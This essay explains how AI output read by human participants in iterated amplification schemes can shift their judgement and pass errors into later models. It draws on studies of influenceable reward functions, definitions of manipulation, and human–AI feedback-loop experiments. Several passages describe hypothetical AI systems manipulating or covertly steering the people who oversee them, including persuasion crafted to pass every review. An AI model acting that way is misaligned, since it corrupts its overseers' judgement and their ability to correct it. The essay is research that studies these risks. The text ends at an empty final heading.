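# How AI outputs can influence the human participants in iterated training schemes

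## How iterated schemes use people, and where AI output reaches them

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model on examples of what a person does. Engineers record someone's behaviour, such as how a driver steers or the replies a support agent types, and adjust the model until it predicts what that person would do in the same situation. Whatever the person does counts as correct, so any departure from it by the model is an error.

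The method is limited because even a perfect copy of a person is no better at the job than the person, though it runs faster and engineers can run as many copies as they can pay for. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using those two advantages to get past this limit. In the first step, amplification, the person gets several copies of the model as assistants, so that together they manage more than the person could alone. In the second, distillation, engineers train a new, faster model to reproduce what the assisted person does. The new model becomes the assistant in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

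Distillation, in the broad sense, means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheap today, according to *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Christiano's scheme is unusual because the system that engineers distil includes a person, called the participant from here on. Participants spend much of the working day reading text that a model wrote. This reading can change what they believe and what they think to ask, and the next model will copy them with those changes. It matters a good deal whether participants remain a sound standard under these conditions, because the scheme has no other standard to fall back on.

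### Three rounds on one task

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) gives the example of writing a research report on climate change interventions. This task can be split into first listing the most promising interventions and then answering narrower questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M.

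In round one, H has no assistant. H answers hundreds of small questions about emissions and costs decently. H also attempts the full report, but it is thin because one person cannot read the whole field. Engineers then train a model, M1, to predict H's answers. If the training goes well, M1 answers small questions about as well as H does, and its full report is about as thin.

In round two, H gets the same assignment and several copies of M1. H asks one copy for the list of interventions, another about food waste, and a third about how nations might coordinate. The replies arrive in seconds. H reads them, throws out one that makes no sense, asks a follow-up question and writes the report. H and the copies together make up the system Amp(M1). Its report is better than the one from round one because H could spend the time weighing answers instead of finding them. Engineers then train M2 to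 produce that report from the assignment without the intermediate questions.

In round three, H works with copies of M2. H no longer needs to ask about food waste in particular and can ask for a comparison of every agricultural policy. The reply is as good as what H and several copies of M1 produced together a round earlier. M3 learns to imitate Amp(M2), M4 learns to imitate Amp(M3), and so on.

A commenter under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, counts the people each model imitates. Suppose the starting model is a rock and H consults two copies of the latest model each time. Then M1 imitates one person, M2 imitates a group of three (H and two earlier selves), M3 imitates a group of seven, and the nth model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. In the group of seven, four people work without help and three write only after reading answers from below. The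 person at the top, who gives the system's final answer, reads such answers in every round after the first.

### Why anyone iterates

Engineers need a signal of good performance to train a model. A program can supply it for the board game Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network. An unaided person can't demonstrate these tasks or judge someone else's attempt.

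The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn from people's opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be far from right. It could also learn from how transit systems actually turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Instead, a person splits the question into how useful each design is, what it costs, and what could go wrong. The question of usefulness splits again, into which groups of riders each design serves badly and how often the trains will be late. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If the person working with copies of the model does even slightly better than one copy alone, the model can learn from the result, and the next round starts with a better model.

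The other reason is money. Wu and colleagues wanted a model that summarises whole novels, but a person judging such a summary unaided has to read the novel first. They estimate that collecting data this way costs over 50 times more per data point than their method, in which people work from summaries of the parts.

Researchers have continued to propose AI assistance for judges since the 2018 proposal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities increasingly exceed the overseer's, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) groups iterated amplification with several related methods, including AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's work, and debate, in which models argue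 opposite sides before a judge. When the judge is a person, that person reads AI output before giving the verdict used in training, so the concern about AI output influencing its readers applies well beyond one scheme.

### The 2018 system and its moving target

Christiano and colleagues built a small version. They call the model X and the assisted system Amplify^H(X), which is Amp(M) in other letters. Four processes run side by side:

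1. The system draws a question. H poses a subquestion, X returns a subanswer, and this repeats a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer. The system stores the whole exchange.
2. A second model, the "human predictor" H′, learns from the stored exchanges to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ then takes H's place, works with X as H would have, and turns out question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
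4. X learns to predict those answers directly.

The predictor saves human time. It needs far less data than X would, because it only has to learn how H divides questions and combines replies. In one test problem, 64 items are shuffled repeatedly in the same way, and the task is to find where a given item lands after an even number of shuffles, 2k. H asks X where the item lands after k shuffles, then asks where an item starting from that place lands after k more, so H never computes a long chain. X's answers are random at first, so only the shortest questions are answered correctly. X learns those answers, and slightly longer questions can then be answered correctly too.

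Christiano and colleagues retrained H′ continuously because it predicts how H responds to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing. A predictor fitted to H's reactions in the first hour, when X's replies were mostly noise, would poorly predict H's later reactions.

The system worked on five toy problems of this kind. It learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. It consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But H was a short hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave open whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

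Using a program in place of a human H matters even more for the question of influence. In the problem about finding the shortest path through a network, the program checks whether the next step that X proposes is connected to the current one, and returns a question mark if it isn't. It applies this check the same way on every call, so retraining H′ only had to track changes in what H read. A human H who has read several thousand of X's answers may also start to ask different subquestions, or stop checking a type of answer that has usually been fine. H′ would learn these new habits as faithfully as the old ones, and nothing in the loop would detect them as mistakes.

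A comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows why. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents that program as the model for the scheme. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves amplifies a neural network, which then learns to predict the search's choices. Iterated amplification uses the same loop, but in Go the rules determine the winner, regardless of what the network has learned. Iterated amplification has no such outside objective, as Christiano and colleagues stress. Its goal is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, including the value judgements this involves, so the goal drifts if the person's judgement does.

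Wu and colleagues later ran a related scheme at OpenAI with real participants. A fixed program cut each novel into passages. Hired labelers wrote summaries of the passages or chose the better of two model-written summaries, and the model trained on the results. For longer stretches of the book, labelers who had not read it worked from summaries by the best available model, and the team repeated the process with newer models. The final model matched human summaries on about 5% of books. This scheme also had a moving target, because after each round of training the model worked from its own new summaries, which differed from those it had trained on. The problem was worst at the upper levels, which covered the longest stretches, but the team did not measure it systematically.

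*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks. That seems fair if it refers to the full scheme. In the book project, a program divided the task, although Christiano wanted people to do this. Much of the training also rewarded the model for summaries that labelers preferred, rather than teaching it to imitate the labelers.

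### Why imitate, rather than set a goal

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, which gives the model a goal and rewards progress towards it. Human performance doesn't limit what the model can learn, which makes the method both appealing and troublesome. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they reward a stand-in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that maximises user satisfaction ratings, which may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones. Imitation training doesn't reward such manipulation unless the people being copied do it too.

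Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the strongest version of this case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and an advanced imitator is by assumption a good one. Most of their paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary, several of which involve some goal-seeking part of the model taking control of the rest. They do see an extinction risk in agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward.

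The claim covers less than its title may suggest to a reader of current AI news, because today's leading language models are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as starting from a purely predictive model and then going through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point.

The safety in this claim also depends on the person, and an earlier theorem makes that dependence exact. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) design an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of its demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability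 under the imitator has an upper bound. In a toy test with a simulated travel agent whose clients quit after bad recommendations, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs. The theorem doesn't cover events that are likely under the demonstrator, so it gives no protection against harm that an unsound demonstrator would be likely to cause.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, an early forum discussion, begins with a proposal to record a household at a computer and run many fast imitations of them. One reply objected that people are reasonably benign while they hold little power over others, and that imitations with a great deal of power might turn on everyone else. The proposer answered that the recordings could come from well-adjusted people, and that the way to judge any worrying scenario is to ask what the real household would do if someone called them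 in to decide.

That is a sensible test for a model of H alone, but for M2 it means asking what H would do after a day of reading M1's output. Cohen and Hutter's two premises are about human beings as they have been throughout history. H at the head of a team of M1 copies is slightly different, being more capable than H alone and exposed to text that no earlier person had read. The argument needs the premises to hold for H in that position too. They may well hold, but the historical record doesn't support them there in the way it does for people in general.

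### What a participant reads

In round three, H works on the climate report with copies of M2. The subanswers are the most obvious AI text H reads. H asked for them, and the purpose of amplification is for H to rely on them. Christiano and colleagues expect that a very capable model could choose the subquestions too, in which case AI output would also determine what H investigates.

H may also edit M2's draft of the report, or compare two drafts and pick one, as the book labelers did. When H writes a draft unaided, a critic model may comment on it, and H reads the critique before revising. A critique, unlike a subanswer, is about H's own reasoning and where that reasoning went wrong.

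Participants who never ask the assistant a question can still pick up its output from notes and records, a route that is easier to overlook. In the household proposal, the real people step in only when the imitator is unsure, and they catch up by reading the record of recent actions, perhaps the last hundred, most of which the imitator chose. The discussants compared the imitated person to an amnesiac who can review past actions and leave notes. Designs made of short repeated loops, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy favours, would rely on notes in a similar way. In the book project, each new passage came with summaries of the earlier ones, usually written by a model.

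The next model learns, among other things, how much weight H gives to all this text. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes an old finding about automation, that people do worse both when they defer to a machine that is wrong and when they ignore one that is right. An imitator of Amp(M2) copies the results of both H's deference and H's judgement, and the training data does not separate them. Most of this influence is ordinary, but at the extreme it includes messages that stop a person from judging soundly at all.

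The case for the scheme assumes that none of this replaces humans as the source of the model's behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the stronger model as staying aligned because all its capabilities and behaviours originate from human supervision. Hubinger has a similar hope for the limit of the process, a vast tree of people consulting one another. Because the tree consists only of humans, Hubinger hopes that they will shape its answers, rather than "memetic selection", the spread of ideas that survive because they are good at spreading.

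In round one the assumption is true, because H relied only on H's own reading and judgement. By round two, H's report rests on a list of interventions that M1 proposed, and H's supervision consists partly of reactions to M1's output. From then on, each model imitates someone who has read a model's output, and that person may no longer be a sound reference.

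## When a person changed by AI output is still a sound reference

Amplification is meant to change people's answers, so a change in H's climate report after a day of reading M1's output isn't damage in itself. Engineers need a way to tell which changes leave H fit to imitate, and the obvious tests all depend on whether the person endorses the change.

Two cases are useful for trying them out. In the food-waste case, H thinks that wasted food causes a trivial share of emissions. A copy of M1 replies that the share is closer to a tenth. Suppose the reply is true, and H moves food waste up the list of priorities. In the spraying case, a copy of M1 argues that the whole climate budget should go to spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun. The copy fluently answers each of H's objections until H runs out of them and writes the recommendation into the report. Suppose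 this argument is bad and H can't find the flaw.

A good test should pass H in the food-waste case and fail H in the spraying case.

### Asking in the morning or in the evening

One could ask H in the morning, before H has read anything, whether H would accept the change, but the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. Asked "would you accept becoming a person who ranks food waste near the top?", H says no, because by H's morning beliefs that would be a mistake. Asked "would you accept a better figure from a reliable source?", H says yes. The spraying case works the same way. H doesn't want six hours of repetition to wear down a considered view, but is probably happy to hear the best case for spraying and be persuaded if it is convincing. Whoever writes the question has to decide which description fits the change, but the test was meant to determine that.

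Asking H in the evening gives a clear answer, but the answer is the same in both cases. H endorses the new view of food waste and also endorses spraying, because the argument led H to do so. Any persuasion that goes deep enough will pass this test. Waiting a night helps a little, because a person who gave in from tiredness may change their mind after some sleep, but it doesn't help with persuasion that lasts.

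Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step and receives a reward for each action. Normally one fixed reward function scores every action. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

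In their simplest example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to the system doing nothing and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to being shown more and −100 to the system doing nothing. If the system stops showing them, he reverts to his natural state. The totals over three steps, starting from the natural Bob, are as follows.

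| Whose preferences score each step | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The starting Bob wants the system to leave him alone, but the other two scoring rules make converting him the best policy. Under moment-by-moment scoring, conversion loses 100 points at the first step and makes up the loss by the third. When the final Bob does the scoring, conversion comes out ahead even with a single step, because the converted Bob looks back and gives it 100, while the natural Bob would have given inaction 10.

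Final scoring therefore lets a system influence people in any way, as long as the influence works. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings comes closest to this rule, since raters judge a response after they have read it. The same would apply to the labelers who compared summaries in the book project.

Scoring by the starting preferences looks much safer, but it has its own problems. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he drifts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and add that relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because the locked-in Bob will just ask for more of the same. This is a serious limitation in an iterated scheme, since the "starting" H of round five is H as they were after round four. Judging by earlier preferences protects H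 only if those preferences predate any exposure to AI output.

Acting on a person's starting preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

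They compare eight scoring rules, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. One scores actions by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. For H, that would mean using the judgements H would have reached without the assistant, which gives up any improvement in judgement the assistant might bring. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Doing nothing would leave H to work alone, so the rule would often forbid amplification altogether.

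### Why the scores can't settle it

A better rule may not fix this. Carroll and colleagues describe a second person, Diana, who is scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her into exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once she is up and energised, she is glad of it and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two differently. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would be inclined to let it nudge Diana.

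In both the food-waste and spraying cases, morning H can rate the new report poorly and evening H can rate it well. When that happens, a rule based only on those two ratings has to pass both changes or fail both.

This result shouldn't be relied on too heavily. The values in the Bob example are invented, and a different choice would make the conflict disappear. Adding up scores across different versions of a person also assumes that a point is worth the same to each version, which philosophers dispute. Finally, the model covers systems that maximise reward, so the incentive to convert people doesn't apply to pure imitators, though engineers still have to decide whose judgement to use when they choose which H to copy.

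A more promising approach is to separate beliefs from preferences. Carroll and colleagues say it seems strange to call something a change of reward when the person has only learned a fact. One could score each action as the person would score it with correct beliefs. This works well for the food-waste case, since a third party can look up the share of emissions. It helps less with the spraying case, where the argument mixes forecasts about rainfall with judgements about how much risk to impose on people not yet born. H's written answer mixes them too, and an imitator learns the mixture. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate beliefs from preferences using human feedback. They also don't expect to find a person in the ideal condition to judge, and the philosopher Roderick Firth concluded that an ideal moral observer would have to be omniscient.

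The dispute also came up, less formally, in comments on a proposal by the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth for safely taking advice from a machine slightly smarter than its user. Wyeth starts from the idea that a person can apparently study decision theory, make better decisions as a result, and stay aligned with their future self. People generally trust that more time to think would do them good. One commenter replied that common experience contradicts this. The commenter had shaken off a lot of conditioning and state propaganda, and was now quite unaligned with their past self.

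Most readers will side with the commenter's later self, though Bob would describe his own change in nearly the same words after a month of conspiracy videos. One can defend Wyeth by saying that the propaganda had distorted the commenter's beliefs but not their deeper aims, so the past self would have welcomed the change if properly informed. That seems right for a good deal of propaganda, and probably for most of what H learns from M1. But it assumes that someone can tell deeper aims from beliefs, which Carroll and colleagues doubt.

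Another commenter objected that human values are too complex for any proof about harm, and that they change under reflection anyway. Wyeth answered that the proof needn't describe anyone's values, only show that the user can expect no harm by the user's own values, whatever those are. This answers the objection about complexity but not the one about change. If advice can alter a person's values, anyone stating a guarantee in terms of those values has to specify whether they mean the values before the advice or after it.

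### Reviewing how the argument worked

Christiano's test looks at how the person got from morning to evening, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. Suppose someone tells H in advance, "You will hear an argument from this source, you will evaluate it correctly, and you will end up believing X." H can then accept X without hearing the argument. So an evaluation has gone wrong if H, fully understanding how it went, would not think that H should have been persuaded.

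In the food-waste case, a full account might show that H asked for a figure, checked where M1 got it, and then accepted it, a process H would stand by. But if H accepted the figure only because the reply sounded confident, H might well disown the process, even though the figure is true. That judgment seems right, because M2 will imitate H and pick up the habit of believing confidently stated figures along with the figure itself.

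In the spraying case, the account might show that H raised the same worry about rainfall three times, then dropped it at 5:40 without having heard anything new. H would probably disown dropping it that way too, so the test would catch a problem that asking H in the evening missed. So far, this test does better than the others.

It has more trouble with a really clever argument, where H never flagged and every step looks valid. Christiano calls this an "unreasonably compelling argument", one that convinces people without giving them good reason to be convinced. At the extreme, such arguments could convince people of almost any position. He assumes that arguments made by other humans usually make a decent evaluator's beliefs more accurate, and he worries about arguments from something more intelligent. The danger is therefore in the later rounds. M1 argues about as well as H does, but M6 imitates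 a large organisation of assisted people, which H has no experience of arguing with.

Nobody fully understands their own thinking, so Christiano suggests reviewing it in stages. The reviewer reads an outline of how H evaluated the argument, rather than the argument itself. The outline has steps such as "I concluded that x followed from a and b", with the contents of x, a and b hidden. If the outline still looks convincing but the argument is bad, either one of the steps contained something unreasonably compelling, or the outline itself misled the reviewer about whether those steps should convince anyone. In the first case, the reviewer opens that step and reviews it in the same way.

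If outlines can mislead H, an attacker might construct what Christiano calls a fixed point. This is an argument that convinces H, whose outline also convinces H, as does the outline of H's review of that outline, and so on without end. Further review would never catch it. It would therefore limit what he calls security amplification, the effort to make a group of copies harder to corrupt than any one of them. However many rounds engineers ran, corrupting the system would be no harder than finding that argument.

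Christiano is not sure that this would be a failure. He grants that a plainly wrong argument might keep convincing people however carefully they examine how it convinced them, but he finds it very hard to come up with a plausible example. If an argument does keep convincing people under that scrutiny, that is fairly strong evidence that it convinces them for reasons they endorse, and he is then unsure what calling it "unreasonable" would mean.

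This is persuasive, but more so for some conclusions than others. Whether spraying would disrupt the monsoon is a fact about the atmosphere, and an argument could pass every review H can carry out and still be wrong about it. All the reviewers are H or imitations of H, so they are likely to share the same blind spots. For conclusions about values, there may be no such outside fact, and Christiano's hesitation is much harder to dismiss. An engineer with no standard other than H would have to count an argument that passed H's reviews as correct.

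Review also has to end at some point. People make some judgements in twenty seconds and without reasons, and a few of these intuitions may be badly unreliable. A reviewer can ask the question again with different details, or treat the intuition as one piece of evidence among several. Christiano thinks the method is more likely to fail at an earlier stage, because people turn out to be unable to judge arguments from outlines and have to read them directly. He points out that researchers can test this with human volunteers, without waiting for powerful AI.

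### Definitions of manipulation

His test suggests a working definition of manipulation as influence by means the person would reject if they fully understood them. This definition depends only on the person influenced, while most in the research literature also depend on the system doing the influencing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward or lowers its error in training. It has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which distinguishes systematic influence from accidents. Influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. When people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues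 call it persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. On the account of harm they discuss at most length, a system harms a person if that person would have been better off had the system not acted.

The spraying case fits all of this poorly. M1 learned by imitation, and its training never rewarded it for persuading H. It may have picked up pushy habits from the text it learned to copy, a route that Carroll and colleagues warn about, but then it has the habit without an incentive in the usual sense, and it need not have planned anything. H knew that M1 was arguing for spraying, but may not have known what effect six hours of argument would have. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person must be unaware of before influence counts as covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the European law should define its terms, accepts that more covertness tends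 to go with more manipulation, and treats covertness as a good stand-in for manipulation that sometimes backfires.

Harm raises the difficulty that Bob illustrated, because calling someone worse off requires a comparison. If we compare the person with who they were at the start, every change counts as harm, including H's better figure for food waste. If we compare them with how they would have changed anyway, somebody has to decide what that change would have been. Some researchers avoid the issue by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning would then count as manipulative. Amplification would count as manipulative for the same reason.

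They also point out that a system can manipulate people with true statements. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real recent crashes. The food-waste case could involve the same kind of manipulation. If M1 had ten relevant figures and passed on only the one that favoured food waste, H would have learned a true fact and still ended up with a worse list. Christiano's test can detect this only if "full understanding" includes what M1 left out.

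*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering a person towards an objective hidden from them. It measures manipulation by how far the person's beliefs shift. This measure suits an experiment in which the researchers planted the hidden objective and know which way the AI is steering people. Outside such an experiment, it can't separate the food-waste case from the spraying case, because beliefs shift in both.

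Definitions of manipulation that depend on incentive or intent are useful for deciding what to prohibit and how to train systems without teaching them to manipulate. They are less useful for choosing whom to imitate, because an assistant can make H a worse judge without any incentive, intent or concealment, and M2 will then imitate H's worse judgment.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender platform ask people beforehand how they would like it to influence them, for instance how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Asking both times is better than asking only once. It would flag the change in Bob, since his earlier self objects, but would miss the change in an H who agreed in the morning to hear the case for spraying and was glad in the evening to have heard it.

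### Patient persuasion and ordinary conversation

H's afternoon with the spraying argument is a single, visible episode. Influence spread over months would be harder to spot, a problem Christiano discussed at length with Wei Dai, who has written extensively about philosophical problems in AI alignment. Christiano had described a future in which people's AI assistants screen their messages. Dai imagined telling his own assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, to persuade him of some ideology and get him to spread it to his friends. Dai asked how Christiano's filter would distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics between two people.

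Dai guessed that the filter would model what an uncorrupted Dai might naturally say and flag anything unusual. He worried that this would also catch people who had changed their minds for good reasons. If Dai honestly came to a surprising view, his assistant would advise him not to mention it, because Christiano's filter would flag it. Moral progress would then depend on what filters predict people will think. If the filters were wrong, people could no longer work together to fix them, because every proposed correction would look like a possible attack.

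Christiano would instead have the filter judge a message by its likely effect on the reader, regardless of whether the sender has been corrupted. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one it predicts is most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can also predict that message's effect.

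He supported this with a short derivation. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement they actually report, and X″ their assistant's best guess at X after seeing X′. If the assistant has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't send a message that moves X″ in a direction the attacker can predict, because the assistant would have predicted the movement too and allowed for it. If reading the message pushes X′ in a predictable direction, the assistant can infer that X′ has become a poorer guide to X.

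This carries over to H. If the spraying argument would win over 90% of readers whether or not spraying was a good idea, H's agreement is no evidence in favour of spraying. But if H, checking sources in the usual way, accepts 95% of true figures and 10% of false ones, H's agreement multiplies the odds that a figure is true by 9.5. On this view, H is still a sound reference on a topic to the extent that H's answers would have been different if the truth had been different. The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement, but applying it requires cases in which someone already knows the right answer, and those are scarcest for the value judgements that worried Dai.

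Christiano conceded that the picture gets fuzzier when nobody can say what ideal deliberation is, and Dai pressed him on that point. Dai described an attack in which a conversation about philosophy leads Christiano to a false conclusion through an error that neither he nor his assistant can detect. Christiano replied with a more specific version, in which the attacker thinks of several natural things to say at each turn and always picks the one that most favours some conclusion X. Each remark is unexceptional, though after several the defender may notice that the errors keep pushing the same way. But the defender never sees the remarks that the attacker passed over, and so may be unable to tell a rigged conversation from an honest one in which the good arguments happen to favour X.

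Engineers running an iterated scheme are better placed than that defender, because they own the model. They can ask M2 the same question a thousand times and check whether the replies H read were unusually favourable to spraying. But they can't learn this way whether M2 leans towards spraying in general. If all thousand replies favour spraying, the ones H read will look typical, and the engineers would need answers from people who hadn't read M2's output to see the lean.

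## How a model's errors pass through people into the next model

Suppose M1 is slightly biased towards spraying, so its replies assign spraying a little more of the climate budget than it deserves. M2 inherits whatever part of that bias H includes in the report, and its own training adds some new error. Whether the bias dies out or grows over later rounds depends mostly on how much of it H passes on each time.

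### A toy recursion

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Let d be the part of a model's deviation from the reference that H would disown after a full review. Here it could be the number of percentage points of the budget that a model gives to spraying without good reason. Improvements that H would stand by, such as the better figure for food waste, don't count. Let w be the uptake weight, the fraction of the distance between H's own answer and the AI's answer that H moves after seeing it. Let e be the new error that each distillation adds. If H's own answer is sound, H's assisted answer is off by w·d, and the next model is off by

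d(next) = w·d + e

M1 learned from an unassisted H, so it starts with d = e. With e = 1 and w = 0.9, successive models are off by 1, 1.9, 2.71, and so on. As long as w is below 1, old errors shrink every round, and the total approaches e/(1 − w).

Engineers can also collect a share a of the training data from people who haven't read any earlier model's output. Only the remaining data carry the old error forward, so w becomes (1 − a)·w. The table shows d for the tenth model and in the long run, with a = 0 and a = 0.2.

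| w | Tenth model | Long run | Tenth model, a = 0.2 | Long run, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | grows by 1 each round | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 16 | grows ever faster | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The unexposed data make little difference when H discounts most of what M1 writes, but they matter a great deal when H accepts nearly all of it. At w = 1.1, they keep the error from growing without limit, though it still settles at a high level. For any w above 1, the error settles only if a is greater than 1 − 1/w, which is about 9% of the data for w = 1.1 and half for w = 2.

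A person who moves part of the way towards an answer has a w below 1, but w could reach 1.1 if H became keener on spraying than M1 was. It could also do so if training exaggerated the habits it copied, in which case w stands for H's uptake multiplied by that exaggeration.

Real schemes would break the recursion's assumptions in several ways. Months of reading may permanently shift H's own starting answer, whereas the recursion assumes H starts each round from a sound position. H may choose among several drafts, and if the most appealing draft is also the most slanted, the choice adds error. An average also hides rare failures. A model that is off by one point in every report has about the same d as a model that allocates the entire budget to spraying in one report out of a hundred. Finally, H doesn't adopt all errors at the same rate, because H notices and removes some.

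### One trip round the loop with real people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came close to running one round of such a scheme. They first showed each of 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and asked whether each group was on the whole more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias.

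They then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified about 65% of them as more sad, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to about 15.

Noise in the participants' answers, which matched the true classification only 63% of the time, explains much of this jump. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels, with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias was exactly 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight tilt toward "more sad", it classified every group as more sad, because nothing in the faces predicted the label and the best guess was always the more common one.

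In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 groups alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time.

The most important result here is the change in the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's judgment of that group of faces. These answers rose to 56.3% "more sad" on average, climbing from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. The participants had therefore learned the network's bias and were applying it to faces on which they had no advice, as well as copying individual answers. The toy recursion leaves out this kind of change in H's own starting point.

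Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 people studied the first group's answers, then judged new faces. They called 54.8% of the faces more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group. Another 50 people then worked with the second group's answers. They changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" stayed about the same, at 51.5% compared with 50.6% before.

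The network was much more biased than the human group, so this comparison alone can't show that people trust machines more. Two further groups of 50 help separate the effect of the answers' content from the effect of their label. In one group, participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and participants' "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. In the other, participants saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, and the rate rose from 49.0% to 54.6%, so both content and label contributed. A participant in an iterated scheme is exposed to both, since H reads a model's output and knows that a model wrote it.

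One pass through the network raised the bias from 3 points in the first group to about 6 in the third, and to 11 by the end of the session. If the same doubling happened in every round, the toy recursion would be in its runaway regime. But nobody trained a second network on the third group's answers, so the "snowball effect" in the abstract is an extrapolation from a single pass. The doubling also depended on how noisy the original answers were. Unlike people judging faces at a glance, H can look things up, such as the source of a figure for food waste.

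The unexposed participants in the first group also lost nearly all of their bias with a little practice. They answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% in the later ones. But the network was trained on all their answers, including the early, more biased ones.

Other tasks produced smaller effects. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling rightwards, and worked in turn with three hand-written algorithms. One of these overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. It raised participants' own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and in a follow-up with 50 people and more trials the bias reached about 5 points. An algorithm that was always right cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Amplification aims for this kind of improvement, and people picked it up the same way they picked up the bias.

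The participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. Asking H in the evening how much M1 had influenced the report would therefore be a poor way to estimate w.

In a third experiment, with 100 participants, Glickman and Sharot used pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which drew them as white men 85% of the time. After looking at the pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that it is still unknown how long any of these shifts last.

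### Longer loops

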